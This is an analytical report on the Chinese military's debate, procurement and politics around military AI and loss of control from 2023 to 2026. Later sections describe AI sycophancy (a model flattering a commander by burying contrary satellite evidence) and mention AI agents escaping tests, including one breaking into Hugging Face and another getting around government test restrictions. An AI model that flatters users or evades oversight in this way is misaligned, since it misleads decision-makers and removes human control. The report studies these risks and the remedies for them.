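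The article also describes how humans could lose control of AI without a machine rebelling. Rong and Hu take this idea from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that computers don't need killer robots if they can get humans to pull the trigger. An AI that writes reports, produces images and gains its users' trust could influence a decision to go to war, even if humans still signed every order. Requiring a human to make the final decision wouldn't help in this case. Rong and Hu mainly fear that people with bad intentions would exploit this power, for example by faking battlefield images.

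### "Boldly embrace it"

In their conclusion, Rong and Hu advise readers to "boldly embrace" AGI while remaining cautious, to study it so as not to fall behind, and to strengthen oversight. Their top priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an enemy using it. They propose no pause, no agreement with the United States and no test that a weapon must pass before the PLA uses it.

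An army that fears losing control of AGI has a reason to wait, but it also has a reason to hurry if it fears a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI. Rong and Hu don't say which fear should prevail, but they end with the fear of a surprise attack. In an editor's afterword, Ye Chaoyang gives a similar reason to hurry, writing that nobody can stop technological development and that those who see where it is going will be better placed to win.

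In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had given Congress similar advice, recommending that it fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rong and Hu don't mention this recommendation, but an officer who knew of it could easily have taken the enemy in their final warning to be the United States.

### How typical is it?

The article shows that the PLA's public debate has included the possibility of an AI that humans can't control. Hu's standing gives it more weight than an ordinary column. But he and Rong rely on other people's evidence, and they only ask questions about the most important point.

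Wang and colleagues give the best idea of how unusual the article is. They reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, as well as press reports and officers' public statements. Most of this material was about logistics and about using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The writers and officers worried about scarce data, hidden backdoors in software and AI systems that make things up. They paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting beyond human control.

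The finding on escalation is surprising because Bresnick had found many Chinese articles on the subject. The results probably differ because he searched for such articles, while many of the papers that Wang and colleagues cite are about technical problems such as underwater sensing, where engineers have no reason to discuss superintelligence. The study is therefore good evidence that uncontrollable AI is a marginal topic in the PLA's technical research, but weaker evidence of how much its strategists discuss it.

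The article's English translator found no visible follow-up either. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek, a large language model from China.

Civilians kept discussing superintelligence. In February 2026, People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). Zeng said that training on human feedback probably won't work for superintelligence. He thought it would be safer if such an AI developed its own moral intuition and empathy, and he would rather slow down a little than risk disaster.

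Zeng goes further than Rong and Hu by explaining why a current alignment method might fail and by accepting delay for the sake of safety. He also assigns special responsibility to developed countries with advanced technology, which suits a government whose companies have less computing power than their American rivals. The interview shows that the party's own newspaper will print the argument for going slower, but Zeng is a civilian and can't make commitments for the PLA.

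### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Most specialists doubt that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a state-led effort and that talk of a race served the interests of Western companies. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, noting that policy documents rarely mention AGI and that the term did not come up in a Politburo study session with Xi in April 2025. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 supports their view, because it sets targets for the spread of AI through the economy (70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030) but none for building AGI.

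Matthew Johnson disagreed in an October 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, arguing that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. He relied heavily on policy documents that contain the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In most of them, the phrase seems more likely to mean general-purpose AI, which would remove much of his evidence. AGI could still be central to the strategy, since a vague term can also cover an ambitious plan.

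Statements by Chinese companies would give Johnson better support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "our destination is AGI", and the head of Zhipu, another AI company, has described a similar goal. But a company's ambition isn't state policy, and the companies lack computing power. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much.

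Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defence sector, and Rong and Hu's article reveals only a little about it. The article shows that Hu, a senior military thinker, took AGI seriously. But he and Rong urge the PLA to study AGI and prepare for it, and don't describe a programme to build it. A secret military programme is possible, but to reach the frontier it would probably need huge numbers of the chips that Chinese companies are already short of, and it would be hard to take them without the companies noticing.

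## 2023 to 2026: what the PLA has bought and fielded

To attract companies outside the traditional defence industry, the PLA posts some of its requests for AI proposals online and later publishes notices naming the winners. CSET researchers studied both kinds of document for 2023 and 2024. Their two studies are the best open evidence of what the PLA does with AI, as opposed to what its officers write about it, but they cover software and small projects much better than weapons.

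### Nine thousand requests

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul gathered more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. They counted anything that might support AI or autonomy, including data storage, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI systems the PLA wanted.

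The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. Probasco and colleagues left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, and they found no request for a major weapons system. They chose not to count requests by purpose because many were vague or served several purposes. Other researchers can't easily check their interpretation of the requests, since the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite individual documents.

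Many of the requests were for software that combines data from different sensors, such as satellite radar and drone video, to find and track ships, submarines or satellites. Most targeting requests covered finding, identifying and tracking a target, and a few covered assessing damage after a strike. The steps in between, choosing a weapon and deciding to fire, hardly appear in the study. The PLA did ask for AI to help torpedoes home in on their targets, which affects what a torpedo hits after someone has launched it.

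The PLA also asked for programs that use news, social media and business data to predict unrest or international tension. If Chinese leaders came to rely on such a program, an American president who wanted to signal restraint would have to consider how the software would classify the signal. Probasco and colleagues think Washington may therefore need new ways of signalling.

They suggest that the PLA is especially interested in decision software because it doesn't trust its officers to make good decisions. This is an awkward reason to buy it, because the officers whose judgment the software is supposed to improve are also supposed to notice when it is wrong.

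### Eighty drones and a library of fakes

One PLA request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues don't report what the drones would do or how many people would control them. If one officer looked at each drone for five seconds, he would need almost seven minutes to check all 80. He could set the group's task and boundaries, but he could not follow what each drone was doing.

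At 200 miles, the curvature of the earth also blocks a direct radio link from the ground to any aircraft flying below roughly 6,000 metres. Drones flying lower would need a relay, which an enemy could jam. The designers have to decide whether a drone that loses contact should go home, circle or continue its mission. That decision matters more for human control than the number of drones does, but the study's short description of the request doesn't cover it.

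Another request was for an "intelligent deepfake system". The supplier would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and build a searchable library of samples. An operator could then replace the face or head of a person in a video with one from the library, or generate a new scene with sound.

The PLA also asked for a detector that could spot such replacements. The order was for four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of examples for measuring a model's performance. PLA buyers therefore know how to ask for ways to test a product. They have good reason to want a detector, because an enemy could feed fakes to the programs meant to predict political events from the news.

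### Small contracts, many suppliers

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 notices that included a value add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That total is a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

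The notices list 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won at least two contracts. State-owned defence groups won the largest contracts, which averaged about $747,000. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90, more than any other state-owned company. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that report no state ownership, and their contracts averaged $170,000. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system and one for a decision-support system.

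Many of the requests in the other CSET study set short deadlines of three to six months. The PLA was more cautious about whom it hired, since many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years.

Between May and December 2024, the PLA published 1,249 award notices, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023 (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, apparently by mistake). Their total value rose by only 12.5%, so the average award was slightly smaller.

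### Tests, explanations and a way to stop

Chinese engineers had complained that the PLA lacked agreed standards for testing AI, and the award notices show that it was at least paying for work on the problem. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for an "uncertainty analysis module and verification environment" for deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Such a module could estimate the uncertainty in a program's choices, so that the program passes doubtful cases to a person. Tsinghua University was to write software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues think this software might help to stress-test targeting systems. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm that the notice doesn't identify.

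Shanghai Jiao Tong University won a contract to study a "bidirectional control method" for a decision-making neural network, a title that sounds even closer to the problem of control. The phrase could mean that an officer and the network can each correct the other, but it could also be a technical term unrelated to officers. None of these titles shows that a system must pass a test before soldiers use it.

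Evidence of the other safeguards is harder to find. Probasco and colleagues quote no request that requires an officer to approve an action, a program to explain its output, or a weapon to have an abort function. If the PLA took seriously its own newspaper's rule that the commander has final authority, one might expect the specifications to include it.

But the gap proves little, because Probasco and colleagues quote only a small share of the requests and leave out most of the robots and autonomous vehicles, for which an abort function matters most. A program that identifies submarines by their sound takes no action that an operator would need to abort. The PLA could also put such requirements in classified specifications, or in general military standards that bind every supplier and would not need repeating in individual requests.

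A requirement that software explain its recommendations would be more telling, because it applies to the kind of software in the study. By 2022, Chinese authors had already worried about unexplained recommendations, so it is somewhat surprising that none of the quoted requests mentions the problem.

### The command brain

The PLA's most ambitious idea for AI in command is still the "command brain", which would take part in a commander's decisions. In her study for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organization, Nouwens reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step after unmanned weapons, but a distant one.

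The PLA wants better simulated battles to train its forces and to produce data for a future command brain, so officers and software would learn from the same simulated enemy. If the programmers wrongly assume that American submarines will stay east of Taiwan, the command brain will plan for that, and an officer trained on the same simulation will find the plan sensible.

Nouwens lists political risk and bias among the main obstacles, along with unreliable software and a shortage of trustworthy data and talent. Political risk is serious for the PLA because it is the party's army. A system that ranks options by their chance of military success might recommend a retreat that the party has ruled out, and the officer who built or followed the system would have to answer for the recommendation.

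The people who supply the data can introduce bias. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that subordinates in China filter intelligence to suit their leaders and avoid giving Xi Jinping bad news. Suppose a missile brigade has 30 launchers, ten of them broken, and its commander reports all 30 as ready. A command brain that relies on his report will plan a salvo the brigade can't fire, and better software wouldn't solve this because the error is in the report.

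Politics could also push the PLA towards the command brain. Nouwens suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership might turn to AI to bypass disloyal commanders. The purges of the high command, which by January 2026 had reached Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, make this motive more plausible. *China's Command Revolution*, a dissertation on how the PLA changes its methods of command, likewise describes leaders balancing political control against autonomy according to the risks and benefits they see.

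I would not expect this remedy to work well.

 A disloyal general who no longer makes the plan can still falsify the reports on which the software bases it.

Nouwens also expects AI-enabled command to raise the risk of escalation, because other governments would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or what data it used. Chinese writers usually worry about speed, but even a slow command brain could cause a crisis if outsiders did not understand its recommendations.

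### What the PLA does with DeepSeek

The PLA is buying language models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, dozens of procurement documents over about six months in 2025 called for tools based on DeepSeek, a small number given that the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. In an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from PLA entities that year and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model.

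PLA researchers like DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and runs on Chinese chips. They hope to put versions of it on drones and uncrewed boats so that these can keep working when jamming cuts them off from headquarters, though nobody could correct the model during that time.

Some military researchers report that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes produces unstable or risky tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators also complained that test samples were small and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. Even institutions that support DeepSeek want it to pass military verification and remain under human authority.

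Supporters of wide deployment propose three layers of protection: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. The last two help to show where a model came from and who is using it, but they would not make it less aggressive in choosing targets.

A team at Xi'an Technological University said that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same task would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd because it gives the human planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is barely enough time to read one. The system may well be fast, but these figures don't measure the quality of its assessments.

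The known uses are more modest. A senior designer at the Shenyang aircraft institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team used DeepSeek in its research. The Jamestown Foundation mentions pilot projects and says adoption is at an early stage. None of this shows that a language model is directing PLA units or choosing targets for weapons in service.

### On parade, in drills, in service

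The PLA was investing heavily in AI-enabled unmanned systems and drone swarms before the war in Ukraine, according to ISW's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that unmanned systems drew more attention than tanks at the PLA's September 2025 parade.

| Stage | Examples | What remains unknown |
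|---|---|---|
| Displayed | Ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, all at the 2025 parade; Norinco's P60 vehicle | How much they can do without an operator, and how many units have them |
| Requested or in development | Robot dogs that scout in packs and clear explosives; drones that track targets together | Whether a supplier delivered the dogs; whether the drone patents led to working products |
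| Used in drills | Armed robot dogs made by Unitree | Whether a soldier aims and fires the gun by remote control |
| In service | The TB-001 drone, which the Rocket Force has flown on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan | How much of the flight or the search for targets is autonomous |

"Autonomous" describes very different capabilities in these systems. The P60, which Norinco unveiled in February 2025 as a vehicle powered by DeepSeek, can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. A self-driving vehicle that takes ammunition to the front may crash, but it doesn't choose targets. The TB-001 drone can carry weapons, but its known missions were for reconnaissance, which a drone can do with an operator in control throughout.

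The table therefore contains no confirmed case of a PLA weapon that selects and attacks people without human approval, but it doesn't rule one out. As the Reuters journalists point out, how China's newest weapons work and how widely the PLA has deployed them are state secrets.

### Haste or small trials?

The PLA's short contracts could be a sign of haste. A supplier with four months to write and test a drone program would have to run more than eight tests a day from the start to try all 1,024 combinations of just ten yes-or-no conditions. The P60 also suggests haste, because Norinco unveiled the vehicle only a month after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. Either the engineers integrated a new model very quickly, or DeepSeek does little in the P60 and Norinco wanted the publicity.

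The same contracts could equally be a sign of caution. Probasco and colleagues think many were trials or prototypes, and that the small budgets may mean the PLA had low expectations of each project. It is much easier for an army to admit that a $170,000 prototype doesn't work and discard it than to do the same with a system on which it has spent ten years and a billion dollars.

A delivery date doesn't show when soldiers begin to rely on a product. The PLA could receive a program in four months and then test it for three years, or give it to a brigade the following week. The software in the CSET studies seems more likely to have been bought for small trials, since the contracts were cheap and did not grow between 2023 and 2024. If the PLA had been rushing successful prototypes into general use, some much larger orders should have followed.

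However, larger contracts may have followed in secret. McFaul and colleagues note that their data leave out classified purchases, and that a company that does well in a public contract can gain access to private ones. Small contracts may dominate the public record simply because the PLA doesn't advertise the large ones, so the purchase of a cheap translation program doesn't show that the PLA is also careful about using AI in its missiles.

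What the PLA does with systems after delivery would be better evidence. A careful buyer rejects some prototypes and sends others back, so a record of cancelled projects would support the cautious reading, as would a long gap between a system's first trial and its first large order. The CSET researchers could not determine which of the requested systems worked or which the PLA adopted.

The clearest sign of recklessness would be a lethal weapon in service that searches for targets over a long period and has no abort function. The length of the search matters because many ordinary missiles can't be recalled in their last seconds of flight either, and they aren't generally considered uncontrolled. An operating manual stating that a drone breaks off its attack when it loses contact could be evidence of caution.

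Accident reports would also help, but an accident during a trial would not prove haste, because an army that tests its drones thoroughly will crash some of them. An accident in an ordinary unit would be more worrying, and the PLA's response would reveal more than the accident itself. Grounding every drone of that type until engineers had found the fault would be good evidence that the PLA takes control seriously. Outsiders might never learn of such a grounding, given China's 2025 rules on posting military information.

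## 2026: warnings about AI advice, purges of commanders and talks with Washington

In 2026 the PLA was buying software to help commanders make decisions, and Xi Jinping was removing commanders from their posts. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, thinks the purchases and the removals are connected. He searched eight and a half years of PLA Daily to see how often its contributors promised that a human commander would keep the final say over AI, and published the results in August 2026.

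### Counting a promise

Lim selected about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision about AI-enabled operations, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513.

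The number of articles containing the promise grew 3.4-fold, or about 19% a year, while AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, or about 15% a year. If the promise had only kept pace with AI coverage, it would have appeared in about 117 articles in 2025, 36 fewer than it did.

Most of the difference disappears when the comparison is with the number of articles about AI in command, which roughly tripled. Contributors who wrote about AI in command in 2025 were only slightly more likely to repeat the rule than those who did so in 2018. This still supports Lim's main point that enthusiasm for AI did not displace the rule.

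Lim used a program to search the full text of each article for Chinese keywords, and for combinations of phrases close together, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody read the articles to sort them, so the program could count an article in which an officer merely describes how the Americans keep a human in the loop, or predicts that humans will soon have to leave it. It could also miss an article that states the rule in unusual words. Lim gives no error rate, and he says that the numbers measure how often the newspaper uses a certain framing, not what each article means.

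A count also cannot show that the writers believe what they write, or that a commander would have the time and information to use his final say. Lim calls the repetition evidence of "institutional commitment" rather than sincerity.

He also found that contributors defended human command on operational grounds, such as the commander's responsibility on the battlefield, more than 20 times as often as on grounds of party control. Party control may still matter to them. Lim points out that an officer who defends the commander's authority may be protecting his profession from political interference as well as from algorithms, and he can hardly say so in the CMC's newspaper.

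### The missing commanders

The current purges began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. According to China Leadership Monitor, the purges have since removed several dozen generals and admirals. In October 2025 the party dismissed nine officers at once, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the CMC. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations.

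Of the six generals Xi appointed to the CMC in 2022, only one is left. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* describes him as a political commissar who has spent his career on discipline and personnel. CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* finds removals well below the CMC, in all the services, the five theatre commands and the military academies. When Lim wrote, full generals led only two of the theatre commands, and by one estimate he cites, barely a fifth of the PLA's key posts had a permanent holder.

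In *PLA Watch #17*, Saunders cites research by Joel Wuthnow to note that Xi's earlier purge of the PLA, from 2013 to 2015, mostly left operational commanders in place. Nobody outside the leadership knows why Xi went after Zhang. According to Antena 3's *Cum și-a pierdut liderul Chinei încrederea în proprii generali*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times investigation, Xi wanted to promote the general in charge of internal investigations to a post that would rival Zhang's, and Zhang objected. Other analysts think Xi and Zhang disagreed about how fast the PLA could learn to fight jointly.

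Lim sees a contradiction. PLA Daily's contributors have written for years that nothing can replace an experienced commander, but Xi has removed the most experienced ones while investing in AI. Lim suggests that AI may be Xi's "wager" that machines can make up for what the purges destroyed.

The rule doesn't strictly require experience. A newly promoted officer can sign an order and take the blame for it as well as Zhang could. Experience matters when the software is wrong. An officer who has run landing exercises in bad weather may notice that a plan allows too little time for the crossing, and a career disciplinarian probably won't. (Since China's last war was so long ago, what Zhang and Liu knew about running a joint headquarters may be a greater loss than what they had learned under fire.)

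It is harder to establish that Xi is betting on AI to compensate for the purges. He told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, six years before the current purges began, so he can't have started the programme for that reason, though the purges may have given him another reason to continue it. Lim also offers an explanation unrelated to AI, that seats on the CMC are empty because Xi now runs operations through his personal staff and regards the commission as largely ceremonial.

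In Foreign Affairs in March 2026, Bresnick and his CSET colleagues likewise suspected that Chinese leaders want AI to make up for weak officers. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, but this is weak evidence of what the leaders intend, because leaders who planned to bypass their officers would not announce it in a newspaper those officers read.

New generals may not solve the problem either. Pacific Forum expected Xi to name successors after the Central Committee's plenum in the autumn of 2026. Wuthnow thinks the disruption will pass and worries more about the late 2020s, when commanders with better credentials but less standing may not dare to contradict Xi. If he is right, the PLA could regain officers who can spot a bad recommendation from a machine, but they might not say so when Xi likes it.

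### False reports and clean data

Lim argues that the purges lead officers to enter more false reports into command software, like that of the missile brigade with ten broken launchers. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a reason to report that everything is in order. Lim limits the argument to systems that depend on what people write, such as readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files. Software that finds submarines from sonar recordings is much less exposed to this problem.

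Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles that link AI to the quality or management of data, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some contributors warned that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets. Others described a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model does well on a narrow test but badly in practice. The phrase "data fabrication" also became more common, appearing six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, an eightfold increase in rate.

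But Lim found no article arguing, as he does, that political pressure might lead officers to falsify reports and that the false reports might then degrade the PLA's AI. His searches, using several combinations of terms, turned up articles on civilian statistical fraud, enemy tampering and technical flaws.

He suggests that either nobody can print the connection, because that would blame the chairman's own campaign, or the PLA has not noticed it, but he does not choose between them. The first explanation seems much more likely, since the leadership clearly knows about the lying. At the end of 2025 the CMC issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

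Lim thinks silence is harmful even if officers understand the problem, because an army can't debate a problem in its press if it can't name it there. It could still debate it in classified journals. The CMC can also improve the data without mentioning AI, since preventing false reports improves what the software learns from. But the CMC relies on punishment to prevent them, and punishment is what makes officers afraid to report a broken launcher.

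### Why a suspicious leader might distrust the machine too

Distrust of generals may not lead to trust in software, a possibility Kania had raised in 2017. Xi can question a general he suspects, have him investigated and ask a rival about him. He can't do any of this with a neural network, and even its developers may be unable to explain why it recommends attacking one port rather than another. To trust it, he would have to trust the engineers who built it, the companies that sold it and the officers who supplied its data.

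The PLA also trains its forces to fool machines. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which one side appeared to wipe out the other's artillery but had fallen into a trap. Officers who practise deceiving an enemy's AI surely realize that the enemy can do the same to theirs.

However, software has advantages for a suspicious leader. Engineers can test a program on ten thousand cases, which they can't do with a general, and a program that only gives advice can't organize a coup. Distrust therefore probably gives Xi a good reason to use AI to watch his officers, but little reason to let it decide whether to start a war.

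An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) offers some evidence of the second tendency. It notes that PLA analysts worry about centralized command because it fails when communications do. Their answer has been to give senior officers a better picture of the battlefield rather than let junior officers make more decisions. Technology that could have sped up decisions is then used to tighten control.

This would also weaken Lim's argument about data, because AI of that kind would expose false reports instead of learning from them. Headquarters could use it to compare the missile brigade's report with satellite images and notice that ten of the brigade's launchers had not moved for months.

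Having fewer trusted officers would create a different problem for human control. Suppose 500 decisions a day need a trusted officer's approval. Fifty officers would handle ten each, but if purges left only ten officers, each would handle 50. They would still have the final say, but with only a fifth as much time for each decision.

### Software that agrees with its commander

On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily published an article about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The danger it described, that a commander might trust AI too much, is not on Takagi's list for 2023. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* quotes the article as calling sycophancy a "severe threat" to an army that relies more and more on automated systems.

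According to the article, models tend to agree with users because of how developers train them and the feedback users give. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Suppose when two answers are equally accurate, they choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The developers then train a second model to predict these choices, and it learns to give agreement a slightly higher score. When they train the chatbot to maximize this score, it may learn to agree far more than 60% of the time, because agreeing is an easy way to raise the score.

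This could distort a battle assessment. In a hypothetical case, a commander has fired missiles at an airfield and asks the model to confirm that the runway is closed. Of the model's six satellite images, four show craters and the two latest show aircraft taking off. The model's answer describes the runway as badly damaged, which is true, but mentions the two later images only at the end or leaves them out. His staff write "runway closed" in the evening report. When another officer asks the same model the next day, it has that report as further evidence. The commander then sends his ships within range of the aircraft because he believes they can't take off.

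The PLA Daily writer calls such a closed circle an "information cocoon". According to *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, AGC Communication News' Italian summary of the press reports, the writer also describes this implicit deception as a cognitive weapon of "soft death" that can quietly wear down a commander's independent judgment. The PLA may have little time to prepare for it. *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, cites Chieh Chung, a defence researcher in Taiwan, who says that the PLA tested command tools with language models in battalion-sized units early in 2026. The PLA hopes that a mature version could serve as a frontline commander's AI chief of staff.

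AGC Communication News gives the remedies in detail, and Sputnik Arabic reports most of the same ones. The table applies them to the airfield.

| Remedy | What it could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tests under pressure and "anti-sycophancy" training before deployment | Testers insist that the runway is closed and check whether the model changes a correct answer | Officers may put pressure on it in ways the testers didn't try |
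| A duty to show assumptions, contrary evidence, alternatives and risks | The two latest images have to appear in the assessment | The model may choose weak counterarguments |
| Checks by several models | A second model may notice the aircraft | It may have learned to flatter from similar training |
| Wargames against an opponent | An opposing team has an interest in finding the open runway | A team that fears the commander may let him win |
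| Human oversight and critical training | The commander learns to ask "Is the runway open or closed?" | He is the person the model has been flattering |

The usefulness of having several models check advice depends heavily on how different the models are. If three models each flatter the user in 20% of cases, independently, all three will do so in fewer than 1% of cases. If they are three versions of the same model, the figure could be close to 20%. This is a practical problem for the PLA because it prefers DeepSeek.

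Requiring the model to show contrary evidence looks like the most useful remedy, because it would have to do so even if nobody asked. But the remedies are one writer's proposals, and their publication in the newspaper doesn't mean that the PLA has adopted them.

Western researchers had already raised the same concern. Ten months earlier, Jonathan Kwik had warned that "bootlicking" assistants could be dangerous on the battlefield and proposed better design and training, in a publication presented in the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025). The PLA Daily writer wants both and adds institutional rules. The writer may have read such work, or the problem may just be one that anyone who uses a chatbot soon notices.

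An AI program that flatters commanders behaves much like a frightened subordinate, and the PLA may soon have both. If a brigade reports that all its launchers are ready and an AI model rates the general's plan as sound, neither assessment gives him a reason to doubt the other. PLA Daily can discuss flattery by AI more freely than the fear the purges have caused among officers.

PLA Daily returned to the subject of hidden error in the autumn. In an article that People's Daily's website reposted on 5 November, a contributor wrote that AI had made the battlefield more transparent but had not removed uncertainty from command, only hidden it in every link of the chain. Two weeks earlier, another contributor had opened an article on the momentum of intelligentization with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances change the way armies fight almost by force, and often against the commander's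 will. That remark is in tension with the newspaper's repeated promise that the commander will decide.

### The defence ministry and *The Terminator*

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesman for the defence ministry, about American military AI. The reporter said that the Pentagon wanted American companies to let it use their AI without restrictions, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Fudan University's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026) summarizes the dispute behind the question. The American company Anthropic had refused to let its model Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or large-scale surveillance, and the US government then told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products.

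Jiang's short reply raises several kinds of lost control. He objected to algorithms with power over life and death, a concern about weapons, and to AI with too much influence over decisions about war, a concern about human command. He said such uses could lead to "technological runaway" (*jishu shikong*) and that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* could come true. In the film, a military AI turns on its creators and starts a nuclear war.

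Jiang's warning carries more weight than an article in PLA Daily because he spoke for the ministry. It shows that Chinese military officials are willing to talk publicly about AI that humans can't stop. But Jiang gave no example of an AI system that had escaped control in Venezuela or Iran, and he didn't explain how an army's use of an unrestricted chatbot could lead to the events of the film.

Jiang's criticism works well as a political attack. He condemned the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty and to seek "absolute military dominance", which are standard Chinese complaints about the United States, and he did not mention anything the PLA does. The conduct he objected to is also loosely defined, so a PLA officer could give AI a great deal of influence over a plan and maintain that it was not "excessive".

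The ministry's English and Chinese versions of the reply differ on the most important point, human control of weapons. In English, Jiang says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text lacks this clause and says only that humans must play the leading role in military uses of AI. Chinese diplomats say the same thing as the English clause at the UN, so the translator may have added a familiar phrase. Even so, Chinese soldiers who read the reply in their own language got a vaguer commitment than foreign readers did.

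On 23 April, six weeks after Jiang spoke, PLA Daily published an article on the American conflict with Iran. According to UDN, the article argued that the shift to AI in combat was unavoidable and that the PLA needed AI to win future wars. Chinese AI had already played a small part in the conflict. By 1 March, a Chinese start-up had used AI to label about 2,500 American military assets at bases in five countries and published the results.

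The warning can be sincere despite its political motive. Jiang may well believe both that American haste is dangerous and that the PLA has to keep up. His reply is useful mainly because other governments can quote it back to Beijing if the PLA fields a weapon that chooses human targets by itself.

### Escaped agents and a telephone line

Jiang described a fictional loss of control, but AI agents did escape from tests that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test, as Reuters reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026).

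Civilian officials in Beijing have treated such risks partly as a threat from abroad. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His concern is reasonable, but it differs from the risk of losing control of AI, because an American hacker who used a model to attack a Chinese power station would still control the model.

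In May, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies had issued more practical guidelines. According to The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability under the guidelines to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour and to recover from it, while users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. This resembles the PLA's rule for commanders, with the useful addition that developers have to build the means of stopping the agent. The PLA does not necessarily follow the guidelines for its own agents.

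Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". At the UN in September, China's deputy permanent representative, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Both statements are consistent with what China has told the UN since 2021. Sun's statement specifically concerns crises, so it is more relevant to the PLA than Xi's.

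Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, according to a collection of essays CISS published in June. By then, CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. After another summit in September, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The two governments were to hold the next exchange by November.

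An incident channel could help with a crisis that nobody intended. If an American company's agents escaped and began probing the network of a Chinese naval base, an official in Washington could call Beijing to explain that it was an accident, but only if the official knew about the escape. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the agents that attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July were probably its own. Had the target been the naval base, American officials who received a call from Beijing on 13 July would have sincerely denied any involvement. Their correction a week later might have made the denial look like a lie.

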